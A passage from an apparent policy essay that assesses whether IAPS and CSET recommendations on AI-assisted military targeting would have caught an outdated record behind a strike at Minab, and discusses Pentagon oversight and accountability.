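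According to Hudson, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The assessment could show whether a model detects outdated records, but only if the team includes a test for this.

Crootof also describes a change in how the Pentagon treats its suppliers. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company's government model a supply chain risk. She considers private companies a structurally weak check because they usually have every reason to praise their products. That seems right, and a supplier also can't correct a database it doesn't control.

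Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about more than weapons that select their own targets, and the directive's largest gap is outside that category.

### The recommendations of IAPS and CSET

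Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Each engagement would have one named person accountable for it, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also call for readable logs, legal reviews, more testing, purchasing standards and better training.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, focuses on how AI failures could escalate a crisis. It recommends setting standards such as confidence metrics and limiting AI to narrow questions while people judge matters such as an enemy's intentions. It also wants senior decision-makers to help test the systems they will rely on.

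| Recommendation | Would it have caught the outdated record at Minab? |
|---|---|
| Review of every target at each stage (IAPS) | Only if reviewers had newer evidence |
| Realistic testing before use (IAPS) | Possibly, if the tests included outdated records |
| Training on how the systems fail (IAPS) | Possibly, if staff then stopped expecting Maven to flag old data |
| Confidence metrics (CSET) | Possibly, if confidence fell with the age of the evidence |
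| Senior decision-makers in testing (CSET) | Unlikely, if they were willing to bypass warnings |
| AI only for narrow questions (CSET) | No, since identifying a building is a narrow question |
| Logs of the system's reasoning (IAPS) | Mostly no, but they would help investigators afterwards |
| One accountable person per engagement (IAPS) | No, except by making that person more careful |

The IAPS proposals address the Minab failure more directly than CSET's do, partly because Rosen and Anderson-Samways name outdated data as a danger. Yet neither institute recommends an expiry date for records or a duty to obtain new evidence before a strike. Much of the IAPS research agenda concerns enemies who tamper with AI and models that pursue the wrong goals, and neither is known to have contributed to the Minab failure. CSET's proposed limits on AI would matter more for a nuclear warning, where a leader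 has to guess what an enemy intends.

Assigning responsibility afterwards can prevent some errors. An officer who expects to be named as responsible for a strike has a reason to check how old the picture is. Crootof also argues for compensating civilians harmed by accidents in war, which would give the institution a reason to take more care. Both incentives depend on someone establishing what went wrong, and the Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab from the public and from most of its own officers.
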